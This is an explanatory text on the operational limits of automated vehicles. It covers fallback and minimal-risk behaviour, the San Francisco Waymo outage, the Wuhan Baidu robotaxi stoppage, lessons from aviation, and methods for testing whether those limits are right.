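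Germany's ordinance requires the manufacturer to write repair and maintenance information and give the keeper an operating manual, but the people responsible for inspections need training from that manufacturer. The sections on manufacturers' and keepers' duties don't require the manufacturer to offer this training to independent workshops or limit its price. Any modification to an approved vehicle also needs the federal motor authority's permission before use, which could make it harder to fit another supplier's sensor.

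Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* amends the offenses of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software, according to its explanatory notes. That could deter people from disabling a lockout to avoid a repair. It could also deter honest mechanics from making legitimate software changes if the law doesn't make clear which changes are allowed.

A fair lockout would release the car when it passes a published calibration test, whoever did the work. Any qualified workshop could buy the test equipment at a reasonable price, and the car would record the readings and the technician's identity. The manufacturer could keep its driving software secret and reject a bad calibration, but it would have to accept a good one from a competing workshop.

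## What the vehicle does when a limit is passed during a trip

A lockout can keep a faulty car at the depot, but a radar can also fail on a highway, and rain can become too heavy during a trip. The car must then continue, slow down, change its route, hand over to a person or stop. Which of these is safest depends on what still works and where the car is.

### From the first sign to a stop

The best time to respond is before the car reaches the limit. If cars ahead report heavy rain on the highway, a robotaxi may be able to take city streets or let its passenger out early. It may also be able to stay within its ODD by slowing down, as with the earlier rule that allows driving in steady rain only at 45 km/h or less. If none of these works, the car needs a fallback.

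SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 car whose radar fails, so it can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The ADS alerts the fallback-ready user to take over and slows the car while it waits. Some Level 3 features can also pull onto a clear shoulder by themselves, but they still need the user on roads without a shoulder. If the user doesn't respond, what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy can bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. This function is separate from the ADS because it also has to work when a failure has disabled the ADS completely.

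A Level 4 car has more ways to reach a minimal risk condition. It may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive back to its depot. In another of SAE International's examples, a faulty brake makes a Level 4 car pull to the left. The ADS corrects the steering and continues in a "limp-home mode" until it can stop safely.

A car at 65 mph travels 290 m in 10 seconds, so if the user needs 10 seconds to take over, the car must recognize the limit at least 290 m in advance. It can do this easily for a fixed boundary, such as the end of a mapped highway. But if the sensors detect a fog bank only 100 m ahead, the car will have to drive in the fog for several seconds before the user takes over. Engineers therefore need to set the written limit some way short of what the system can handle.

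### Brief lapses and lasting exits

Some changes end before the car needs to respond. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. On a short stretch where the lines have faded, the feature uses its map, its other sensors and the vehicle ahead to stay in its lane until the lines reappear. This doesn't count as an ODD exit. When the lines fade again a little later for longer, the feature asks the user to take over.

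The standard sets no time limit and leaves it to the ADS to determine when a change requires fallback. How long a car can reasonably continue depends on what replaces the missing information. A 1.9 m wide car centered in a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m of room on each side. If it can only hold its last direction, and that direction is wrong by half a degree, it drifts that far in about 97 m, or 3.4 seconds at 65 mph. A car that can match its surroundings to a map doesn't build up this error and could safely continue for longer.

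A temporary positioning error can also make a car appear to have left its ODD when it hasn't. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers this case for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. If the system then confirms that the car is still inside its ODD, the car may continue at once without entering a minimal risk condition. If the system detects misuse or damage to the car, the car must go directly to a minimal risk condition.

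The rule prevents a car from stopping on a garage ramp because its position estimate jumped by a meter. But the car can't immediately determine whether it has really left its operational design domain, and the rule sets no time limit for finding out. This matters little in a garage, because valet-parking cars may not exceed 30 km/h. At that speed a car needs only about 5 m of braking distance on dry concrete, so it can slow down while it checks. At 65 mph on a highway, a car would travel 58 m if it waited two seconds for a better position estimate.

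### Separate limits for stopping and resuming

When a measurement hovers around a limit, a car with a single threshold may stop and restart repeatedly. Engineers usually prevent this by setting a stricter threshold for resuming than for stopping, a method called hysteresis. Household thermostats use the same method to keep the heating from constantly switching on and off.

For example, if the rainfall limit is 8 mm/h, the operator might let a car resume only when rainfall drops below 5 mm/h. The table compares the two designs over nine minutes of rain.

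| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall (mm/h) | 7.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| One threshold | Go | Stop | Go | Stop | Go | Stop | Go | Go | Go |
| Two thresholds | Go | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |

With one threshold, the car stops and pulls back into traffic three times, and each of those maneuvers carries some risk. Adding a second threshold reduces this to one stop, but the car waits for four minutes in rain that was within the limit, which amounts to a false refusal. The gap between the thresholds should be larger than the ordinary variation in the measurements. An operator can also require the better conditions to last for several minutes before the car resumes.

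The condition for resuming should be stricter after a part fails. A radar that works again after a restart may fail a mile later, so an improved reading isn't enough. The EU's valet-parking rules mention one way to leave a minimal risk condition, which is for a person to switch the car to manual mode and drive it.

### Driving on with reduced capability

A car can sometimes keep driving after a fault. Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that the car keep a copy of its ODD in software and shrink it to a "restricted operational domain" whenever it loses a capability. The car can continue if present conditions fall inside this smaller domain. Otherwise, it has to move to conditions that do, or stop.

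The earlier example of a failed long-range lidar shows how this could work. The failure halves the car's detection range to 50 m, which changes its top speed on each surface. The last column assumes that driving below 45 mph on this highway would endanger the traffic behind.

| Road surface | Top speed before | Top speed after | What the car should do on the highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 76 mph | 51 mph | Slow down and continue |
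| Wet | 58 mph | 40 mph | Slow down and leave at the next exit |
| Icy | 30 mph | 21 mph | It should not have been there before the failure |

The same broken part therefore has different consequences in different weather. Slowing down also takes time. A car that brakes gently from 58 to 40 mph, at 2 m/s², needs 4 seconds and 88 m, and until then it is going too fast to stop for an obstacle it detects 50 m away. Harder braking would shorten this period but give the driver behind less time to react.

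When two parts fail, applying the restrictions for each failure may not be enough. A car might be able to drive in light fog as long as either its lidar or its radar works, so the restrictions for losing each one would allow it. Software that applied both restrictions would then let the car drive in light fog with neither sensor working. The car should therefore stop if it has a combination of failures that its developers haven't assessed.

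Engineers call a controlled loss of function *graceful degradation*. In 2025 work on the subject, Aniculăesei and colleagues demonstrated a controlled transfer of decisions and control when automated driving reaches its limits, according to the 2026 paper *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*. That paper assigns each fault one of three policies: drive normally, drive with reduced capability, or only carry out a stop. The policy determines how much capability the remaining parts must provide.

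For sensing, the paper combines the contributions *q* of the individual sensors as

capability = 1 − (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × (1 − *q*₃).

If a lidar, a camera and a radar contribute 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the total is 0.88. Without the lidar it is 0.70, or 80% of the original. If reduced driving requires 85% and a safe stop requires 60%, the car may only stop. (These numbers are illustrative. The paper also uses invented values, and warns that the score is not a probability and ignores causes that affect several sensors at once.)

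A second test in the paper checks each direction separately, because a car can keep most of its overall capability and still be unable to sense one side. A car that can no longer detect traffic behind it on the right may be able to drive straight ahead for miles, but it can't safely cross the right-hand lane to pull over onto the shoulder.

### When stopping is the hazard

A car that stops in a live lane can be hit by any vehicle that comes up behind it. If the lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and the car blocks it for half an hour, 600 drivers have to notice and avoid the car. If one driver in 10,000 fails to, the chance of a crash is about 6%.

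The damaged car might instead be able to drive one more mile to an exit. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Even if the damaged car were 100 times as likely to crash, its risk over that mile would be 0.02%. On these assumptions, stopping in the lane would be better only if the car would otherwise crash at least once every 17 miles or so. A car with no working brakes or no view of the road might crash that often, but a car that has lost one radar probably would not.

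The risk of stopping depends on the road. In very slow traffic, a rear-end crash is less likely and less severe, and a stopped car mainly causes delay. But the delay can be dangerous if an ambulance is waiting behind the car, and many cars may stop at once for the same reason.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the company's filing with state regulators (Waymo, 2026).

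Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but when their requests for confirmation backed up, the affected cars waited at the intersection for an answer. Asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. The table combines Waymo's timeline with the city's, which comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
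|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars handle them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual volume |
| 5:28 p.m. | Fire department staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
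| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides; staff call again about the same car |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with automated vehicles |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents with automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42 incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles.

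The number of stops overstates the problem in one respect. Waymo pointed out that it includes ordinary delays, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and that over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Someone still had to resolve up to 64 stops in person. The city's count of incidents is probably too low, since staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city documented at least four.

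*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that at a March 2026 hearing, city supervisors watched video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. Waymo apologized, and both sides agreed that first responders do too much of the work of moving disabled cars, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces requests. In May 2026, Waymo supplied more information about its procedures for rider safety during disruptions at the request of state regulators, according to CPUC (2026).

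These changes should help in the next power outage, but an earthquake could also damage roads and cut communications. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

### How remote assistants become overloaded

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Let *N* be the number of cars on the road, *m* the number of requests that the assistants can answer per minute, and *t* the average number of minutes a car drives between requests. When there are more requests than the assistants can answer, the number of cars waiting settles at about

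waiting cars = *N* − *mt*.

Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has 15 assistants who each answer two requests a minute, or 30 in total. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours of driving, so the fleet makes about seven requests a minute. In a blackout, each car might ask once every 12 minutes of driving. The assistants can then keep only 30 × 12 = 360 cars moving. At any moment the other 440 are waiting, and each wait lasts almost 15 minutes.

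| Change | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 15 minutes |
| Half as many requests per car | 80 | 3 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 80 | 1 minute |
| Half as many cars | 40 | 1 minute |

Halving the requests or the fleet cuts the number of waiting cars by more than 80%. An operator can't double its trained staff in an hour, but it can stop accepting rides and send idle cars to park. It should do this when requests start to rise, because a car already waiting at an intersection can't drive off to park.

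The model leaves out how the waiting cars affect one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others in images of the San Francisco outage. The second car in such a line can't move until someone frees the first, so assistants who handle each car as a separate request may not clear the jam.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that a remote driver, who steers the car from a distance, can take over a moving car before it reaches the difficult spot, while a remote assistant can help only after the car has stopped, which may itself disrupt traffic. They also acknowledge that remote driving depends more heavily on a stable network, although Hans works for a company that sells it. Remote driving also requires one driver for every car under remote control. In an outage that affects hundreds of cars and perhaps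 the mobile network too, it would probably become overloaded even sooner than remote assistance.

### The Baidu stoppage in Wuhan

At about 9 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that robotaxis had stopped in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service. A traffic police officer said at least 100 of them had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. That was roughly a quarter of Baidu's fleet of about 400 driverless cars in the city.

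Police reported no injuries, but some cars had stopped on ring roads and elevated highways. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), several drivers rear-ended stationary robotaxis. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* reported that one passenger sat on an elevated road with trucks speeding past on both sides. He couldn't get help through the emergency button, and calls from the back-seat screen kept disconnecting. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, but he was still afraid to get out because he didn't know where he could safely walk.

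The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure". 凤凰网科技 reported in July that the cars stopped where they were because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. Baidu had not published the cause or its repairs by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

If it is right, the cars' sensors and brakes were probably working all along, and the car that eventually reached the shoulder might have been able to do so at the start. Losing the connection is a good reason to end a trip, because the car can no longer get help if something else goes wrong. But it would be better for the car to drive without remote help to the next shoulder or side street than to stop on an elevated highway. It should stop in the lane only if it can no longer drive safely.

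China responded by halting new permits for automated vehicles and telling cities to carry out safety checks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service for about four months. By August 3 it was offering rides again in three districts, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported. FintecDaily describes these as outlying areas with simpler traffic, and one user there found that the app accepted orders but had no cars to send.

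A new Chinese safety standard addresses the same weakness. The June draft required an ADS to control the car sensibly with its onboard systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, 凤凰网科技 reported. The final version takes effect on July 1, 2027, and specifies when a car must begin a minimal-risk maneuver and how it must perform the maneuver, according to 法治日报's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). A Baidu subsidiary helped draft the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

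### Aircraft, which cannot stop

An airplane in trouble has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so flight planning has to account for the distance to a safe landing place. Airlines generally need special approval to fly a twin-engine airliner more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at the speed it can fly on one engine. Approval depends on how reliable the aircraft is and how well the airline maintains it.

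A robotaxi operator could set a similar limit in minutes or seconds. At 40 mph, a car in the middle of a two-mile bridge with no shoulder is 90 seconds from the end. If the car can keep driving safely for only 30 seconds after losing its main computer, it should take another route, even if the bridge is otherwise within its ODD.

On small airplanes, an incapacitated pilot may be the only pilot on board. Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, designed its Autoland system for this emergency, and US regulators first approved it in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if it detects that the pilot isn't responding. It chooses a runway based on distance, weather, terrain, fuel and runway length. It then announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

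The first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers on board. According to the operator, the pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland started automatically because of the low cabin pressure, and they chose to let it continue. Autoland landed the airplane safely at an airport near Denver. The system's radio messages reported an incapacitated pilot, although both pilots were conscious.

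One landing can't establish how reliable the system is. But the design avoids the main weakness of the Wuhan cars, because when Autoland loses its pilot, it looks for a good place to stop and can get there without instructions from the ground. Its task is easier in some ways, since controllers can clear other aircraft out of its path faster than anyone could clear a city street.

### Air France flight 447

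Autopilots on large airliners usually respond to a serious sensor problem by disconnecting and leaving the crew to fly. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The computers detected that the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

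The captain was resting outside the cockpit, and the two copilots had to take over at 35,000 feet, at night and in turbulence. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The crew never recognized the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators found that the sensor failure lasted about a minute, and the aircraft was still high above the sea when the airspeed readings became valid again. If the crew had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have stayed close to its original speed during that time. But the copilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and some of the warnings were confusing. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed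 became too low for the computers to treat as valid, then started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to make things worse.

Crews on other Airbus flights had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so a sudden handover doesn't usually end in disaster. That record may have led people to underestimate the danger. Those crews had the same displays and procedures as the crew that lost control, and nobody could have predicted which one would.

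A Level 3 car hands over to someone with far less training than a pilot, who may have been watching a film, and the next obstacle may be seconds away. Disconnecting at once would be dangerous, so SAE International expects the system to keep driving for several seconds after it asks the driver to take over. The system can also make the handover easier by slowing down, holding its lane and telling the driver what has failed. A message such as "Front radar lost, slowing to 40 mph" is more useful than a chime and a red light, which leave the driver to work out the problem at highway speed.

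## Testing whether the limits are right

A fallback gives no protection if engineers have put the limit that triggers it in the wrong place. Being safe inside the limits is not enough either, as the Roselawn icing accident showed. Anyone who says that a vehicle's limits are right is making three claims:

1. The vehicle is safe inside its limits.
2. It recognizes when it is outside them.
3. The limits fit the place where it is deployed.

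A car that drives flawlessly in light rain supports the first claim, but the second is false if the car can't distinguish light rain from a cloudburst. Even if both are true, the third is false if the city has a cloudburst every afternoon, because the car will have to stay parked much of the time.

### What each kind of test can show

| Test | Safe inside the limits? | Recognizes an exit? | Limits fit the place? |
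|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Covers many combinations, if its models of sensors and weather are accurate | Can create exits on demand | Only with local maps and weather records |
| Test track | Uses real sensors and brakes, but in few conditions | Can stage spray, fog or standing water | Very little |
| Supervised road driving | Uses real traffic, but rare conditions seldom turn up | Few exits, so few chances to check | Yes, if it lasts through every season |
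| Operating data | Many miles, but only where and when the fleet ran | Shows alarms, but missed exits may leave no trace | Yes, including how often the fleet refused trips |

Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of dangerous situations, but the simulator may not produce the conditions the tester asked for. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, examined simulators that use generative AI to create a scene and change it in response to the car. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. In their main experiment, 304 of 360 runs fully met the request and the other 56 met it only in part, so counting requests instead of the scenes produced would have overstated the evidence. Some apparent failures in their wider tests were also faults of the simulator.

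Cui and colleagues propose that testers stop when new runs add little coverage, reveal few new kinds of failure and barely change the estimated failure rate. This is a sensible way to allocate testing resources, but it shows only that more simulation would reveal little, and driving on real roads may still reveal failures that the simulator did not.

A test can also be too easy or impossible to pass. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car merging in front of another at the same speed. If the danger zone extends 5 m on either side of the merge point, the cars collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 m or less. Suppose a simulator picks the difference at random, up to 100 m either way. A car that never reacted to the other would still pass 90% of the time. At the other extreme, a review of 192 crashes produced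 by one automated test generator attributed 151 to the other vehicles. Even a good driver might not have been able to avoid some of those 151 crashes.

The second claim needs tests on both sides of the limit, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would pass every test inside the ODD. The boundary that Christensen and colleagues learned from records also needs tests on both sides, because they set its threshold using only familiar situations. In operation, the car's log is a poor guide to missed exits from the ODD, since it records the car's estimate of conditions. The operator can compare a random sample of trips with an independent record, such as rain gauge readings or a person's review of the video.

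Much of the evidence for the third claim can be gathered without a vehicle. If local records show that rainfall exceeds the car's limit in 0.5% of hours, the fleet will lose at least 44 hours a year, and more once the operator adds a margin for bad forecasts. Making this estimate for every attribute together is harder. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) leaves it to future research to measure how well an ODD covers the target operational domain.

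### Too many combinations

An ODD with ten attributes and five possible values for each has about 9.8 million (5¹⁰) combinations. Testing each combination for one minute, one after another, would take over 18 years.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 value pairs to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. A real set needs somewhat more because some value pairs appear in more than one test, but a few dozen tests are usually enough.

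Testing combinations of a few settings at a time works because many faults depend on only one or two settings. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of fault reports from several software projects, in which pairwise tests could have found over 70% of the faults and tests of every three-way combination about 90%. Finding nearly all of them took six-way combinations.

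Pairwise testing would probably catch a fault that involves only speed and rain, like the one rule 4 of the earlier sample ODD guards against. It could easily miss a fault that requires low sun, a wet road and faded lane lines together. The ten attributes have 15,000 three-way combinations of values, and each test contains 120 of them, so forty tests can cover at most 4,800, or 32%.

Another reason for caution is that the percentages come from ordinary software, in which a given input usually either triggers the fault or doesn't. A neural network may detect a pedestrian in one foggy picture and miss the same pedestrian in the next, so one test per pair shows little. Testing only five rainfall values also leaves gaps, and a car that passes at 5 and 8 mm/h may still fail at 6.

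Engineers often fill such gaps by assuming that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. Li and colleagues checked this on eight openly available autopilots, using merges, lane changes and intersections. They varied the difficulty of the tests by changing how close the other vehicles were. In at least one type of scenario, five of the eight failed or were needlessly cautious in easier versions of situations they could handle. Apollo was too cautious in this way in 12.7% of its merging tests. These are research and open-source systems, and a commercial robotaxi may be more consistent, but its developer would have to show that before leaving out the easier tests.

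### Too few miles

Some failures are so rare that a fleet could drive for years without seeing one. Let *p* be the chance of a failure per mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p* per mile, a tester needs about 3/*p* miles without a failure. A vehicle that failed at rate *p* would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without one.

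Suppose the target is less than one failure per million miles in dense fog. To show that it meets this target, the fleet must drive 3 million miles in dense fog without a failure. If dense fog makes up 0.1% of its driving, it must drive 3 billion miles overall, which would take almost 29 years at 2 million miles a week. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million miles in dense fog.

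Comparisons with human drivers can require even more test driving. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of over 11 billion miles to demonstrate safety statistically. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes an earlier version of the argument, the "approval-trap", in which developers would need billions of test kilometers before anyone could approve the car.

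The fleet needs fewer total miles if it drives where fog is more common. On a route where fog makes up 5% of the driving, 60 million miles would include the same 3 million miles in fog. Engineers can also break the claim into parts. They can use a few hundred measurements to get a fair estimate of how far away the car detects a stationary vehicle in fog of a known density, then calculate a safe speed with the stopping-distance formula. This avoids most of the driving but relies on assumptions about friction and what else might go wrong, so some driving in real fog is still necessary to test those assumptions.

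The strength of the evidence that a monitor recognizes exits from the operational design domain depends on the number of exits tested, not the miles traveled. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of exits, testers need about 300 independent exits with no misses. Three hundred readings from one storm aren't independent, because the same mistake could affect all of them.

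### What a coverage score measures

Developers cannot test everything, so they report coverage, the share of items on a list that their tests or data include. That share depends largely on which list they use.

De Gelder and colleagues give an exact definition. They sort recorded driving into scenario categories, such as another car cutting in, and attach tags, such as "truck" or "decelerating". If *N* is the number of recorded scenarios for a given tag and category, then

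coverage = the average of min(*n*, *N*)/*n* over all pairs of tag and category,

where *n* is the number of examples required. Extra examples of a common situation don't raise the score, so a developer can't make up for missing cut-ins with more hours of car-following.

One test of this method used drone recordings of over 40,000 km of driving on German motorways, with 10 categories and 18 tags. Coverage was 100% when each pair needed ten examples, since the rarest pair had 12 and the most common had over 100,000. Coverage fell below 100% when each pair needed 100 examples.

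None of the 18 tags concerned weather. If a nineteenth tag for heavy rain had no examples, coverage would fall only to 18/19, or about 95%. The data would contain nothing about the condition most likely to matter, but a reader might still think it was nearly complete. An operator should check for tags with no examples before looking at the average.

A broad category can also raise the score without adding information. A second measure, the share of recorded time that belonged to at least one scenario, was about 75%. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised it to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a category as general as "driving on motorway" has the same effect.

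Mühlenstädt and Bause say that most coverage measures count one factor at a time, or two or three together. They propose representing each traffic scene as a graph, in which lanes and road users are points and relationships such as "following" or "opposite" are links. Software can then search for typical patterns in a scene with any number of vehicles, or look for scenes unlike the others. The basic version describes traffic and road layout but not weather, which users have to add if they need it.

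Higher coverage does not by itself show that a car is safer. For ordinary software, there is good evidence that coverage helps to find faults. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets on eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

The evidence for driving is thinner and more mixed. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a method that searches for the causes of violations with random testing and other baselines, giving each the same amount of time. In three of four scenarios, the new method had higher coverage and found more violations. In the other, random testing had higher coverage but found only 7 violations, against 110 for the new method, so choosing a method by coverage alone would have been a mistake. Low coverage is a good reason to withhold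 approval, but high coverage is a much weaker reason to grant it.

### Testing in proportion to real conditions

A list that includes every condition can still give the wrong failure rate if the tests don't reflect how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with software that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the software's accuracy there is 90.7%. Pairwise testing causes the same distortion because it tests blizzards about as often as dry afternoons.

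*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a partial remedy. Engineers first choose combinations of ranges, then draw exact values within them, often based on how frequently those values occur in the real world. They may also group the results and keep only the center of each group, which saves time but can discard the extremes.

Wiesbrock's method builds the frequencies into the ODD itself:

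1. Engineers list the objects and conditions in the ODD and divide each attribute into classes, such as light and heavy rain.
2. They look up how often each class occurs, for example in weather records.
3. They describe how attributes depend on one another, such as "no snow in warm weather".
4. An algorithm calculates how often each combination occurs, keeping the frequencies from step 2 and following the dependencies as closely as possible.
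5. Software draws test cases at random from the result and picks exact values within each class.

With the fourth step, engineers don't have to estimate thousands of combinations by hand. Suppose 30% of days are cold and it snows on 10% of all days. If temperature and snow were independent, 7% of days would be both warm and snowy. The rule against warm snow assigns all the snow to cold days.

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
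|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |

Engineers can specify looser relationships in a similar way, by drawing a curve for the usual temperature at each hour and setting how closely the actual temperature follows it. The algorithm then treats the task as a transport problem, moving probability toward the curve at the lowest total cost without changing the overall frequencies.

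The main example is an automated train that has to detect obstacles. The weather model includes season, time of day, temperature, rain, visibility, wind and the position of the sun. A track has three to seven sections, each with a length, curvature and direction. High-speed lines tend to have longer, straighter sections than urban ones. The model also includes signals, a station, woods and two roads with cars. It produces scenes that a simulator can render, but some parts are simple, such as cars that keep a constant speed as they approach the railway.

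Because the test cases are a random sample, ordinary statistics can determine how many are enough. Let *p*₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* the rate that the developer expects. The number of tests is at least

*n* = (*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²,

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and of approving a bad one. Both are 1.645 if those risks are 5%. If the developer expects a failure rate of half the limit, a limit of 1% requires about 3,100 tests, but a limit of one in a million requires about 32 million. The model makes the answer meaningful, but it doesn't solve the rarity problem.

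An overall rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses people with dark skin at twice that rate, but passes on average because it misses people with light skin far less often. The same could happen with snow and dry weather. Wiesbrock proposes testing each group separately, which requires a full set of tests for each. Otherwise, a sample of 3,100 would include only about three cases of a condition that occurs 0.1% of the time.

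Wiesbrock has demonstrated the model and plans to use it next to evaluate a detector. According to the paper, even a rough statistical model did better than combinatorial selection in Wiesbrock's earlier experiments with colleagues. Another risk is that the model treats attributes as independent unless someone specifies otherwise. If the link between cold and strong wind were left out, the model would produce too few tests of a delivery drone on cold, windy days.

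### Working backward from the harm

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start from accidents instead of frequencies. Their valet-parking study, which includes the run-time monitor described earlier, also presents a method for choosing what the ODD should contain and judging whether the tests support it.

The researchers first draw a graph of the car's abilities and the conditions each one depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on weather, light and the angle of the sun. Next, they trace the possible causes of a collision with a pedestrian. These include the conditions that impair detection, as well as speed and wet, snow-covered or gravelly surfaces, which affect braking. They then divide each condition into measurable classes, such as five grades of fog, the worst with visibility below 60 m.

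A fault tree records how the events combine. An AND gate means all the causes must occur together, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The researchers convert the tree into a Bayesian network and attach probabilities, which initially come from experts and may later come from simulation.

In an invented example, the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog, and 5% of driving is in fog. Averaged over all conditions, the chance of a miss is about 2%. Once the car measures fog, the network raises that chance to 20%, whereas a fixed figure from a test report would not change.

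Separate networks assess whether the training data were complete, how stable the detector's output is and whether the tests were adequate. To assess stability, the method runs the detector several times with random parts of its neural network switched off and measures how much the output varies.

The check on training data is the weakest of the three. It divides the number of times relevant scenarios appear by the total number of samples, so 500 nearly identical pictures of one foggy car park would raise the score as much as 500 different ones. De Gelder and colleagues' measure, which ignores examples beyond a set number, would handle this somewhat better.

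The researchers built the software and ran it in a driving simulator, where a script changed the weather and the network updated its confidence scores. They don't report whether the scores were calibrated, so the method is more convincing as a way to plan tests than as a measure of safety. Combined with Wiesbrock's frequencies, it could direct testing toward conditions that are reasonably common and closely linked to serious harm.

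### Conditions nobody listed

Both methods depend on a list and can't assign a probability to anything missing from it. Road driving can give a rough idea of how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of observations. The result approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

Suppose a developer classifies 100,000 hours of driving by the most unusual condition in each hour, and 40 conditions appear only once. The chance of meeting a new condition in the next hour is about 40 in 100,000, or one in 2,500. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would then meet about four new conditions a day. Most would be harmless, like a parade of tractors, but the estimate can't identify the dangerous ones. It also applies only to places and seasons like those in the sample, so an estimate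 from 100,000 summer hours wouldn't account for black ice.

A low rate of surprises is evidence that the limits fit the place. If the rate stays high, the developer should keep a person in the car longer or shrink the service area.

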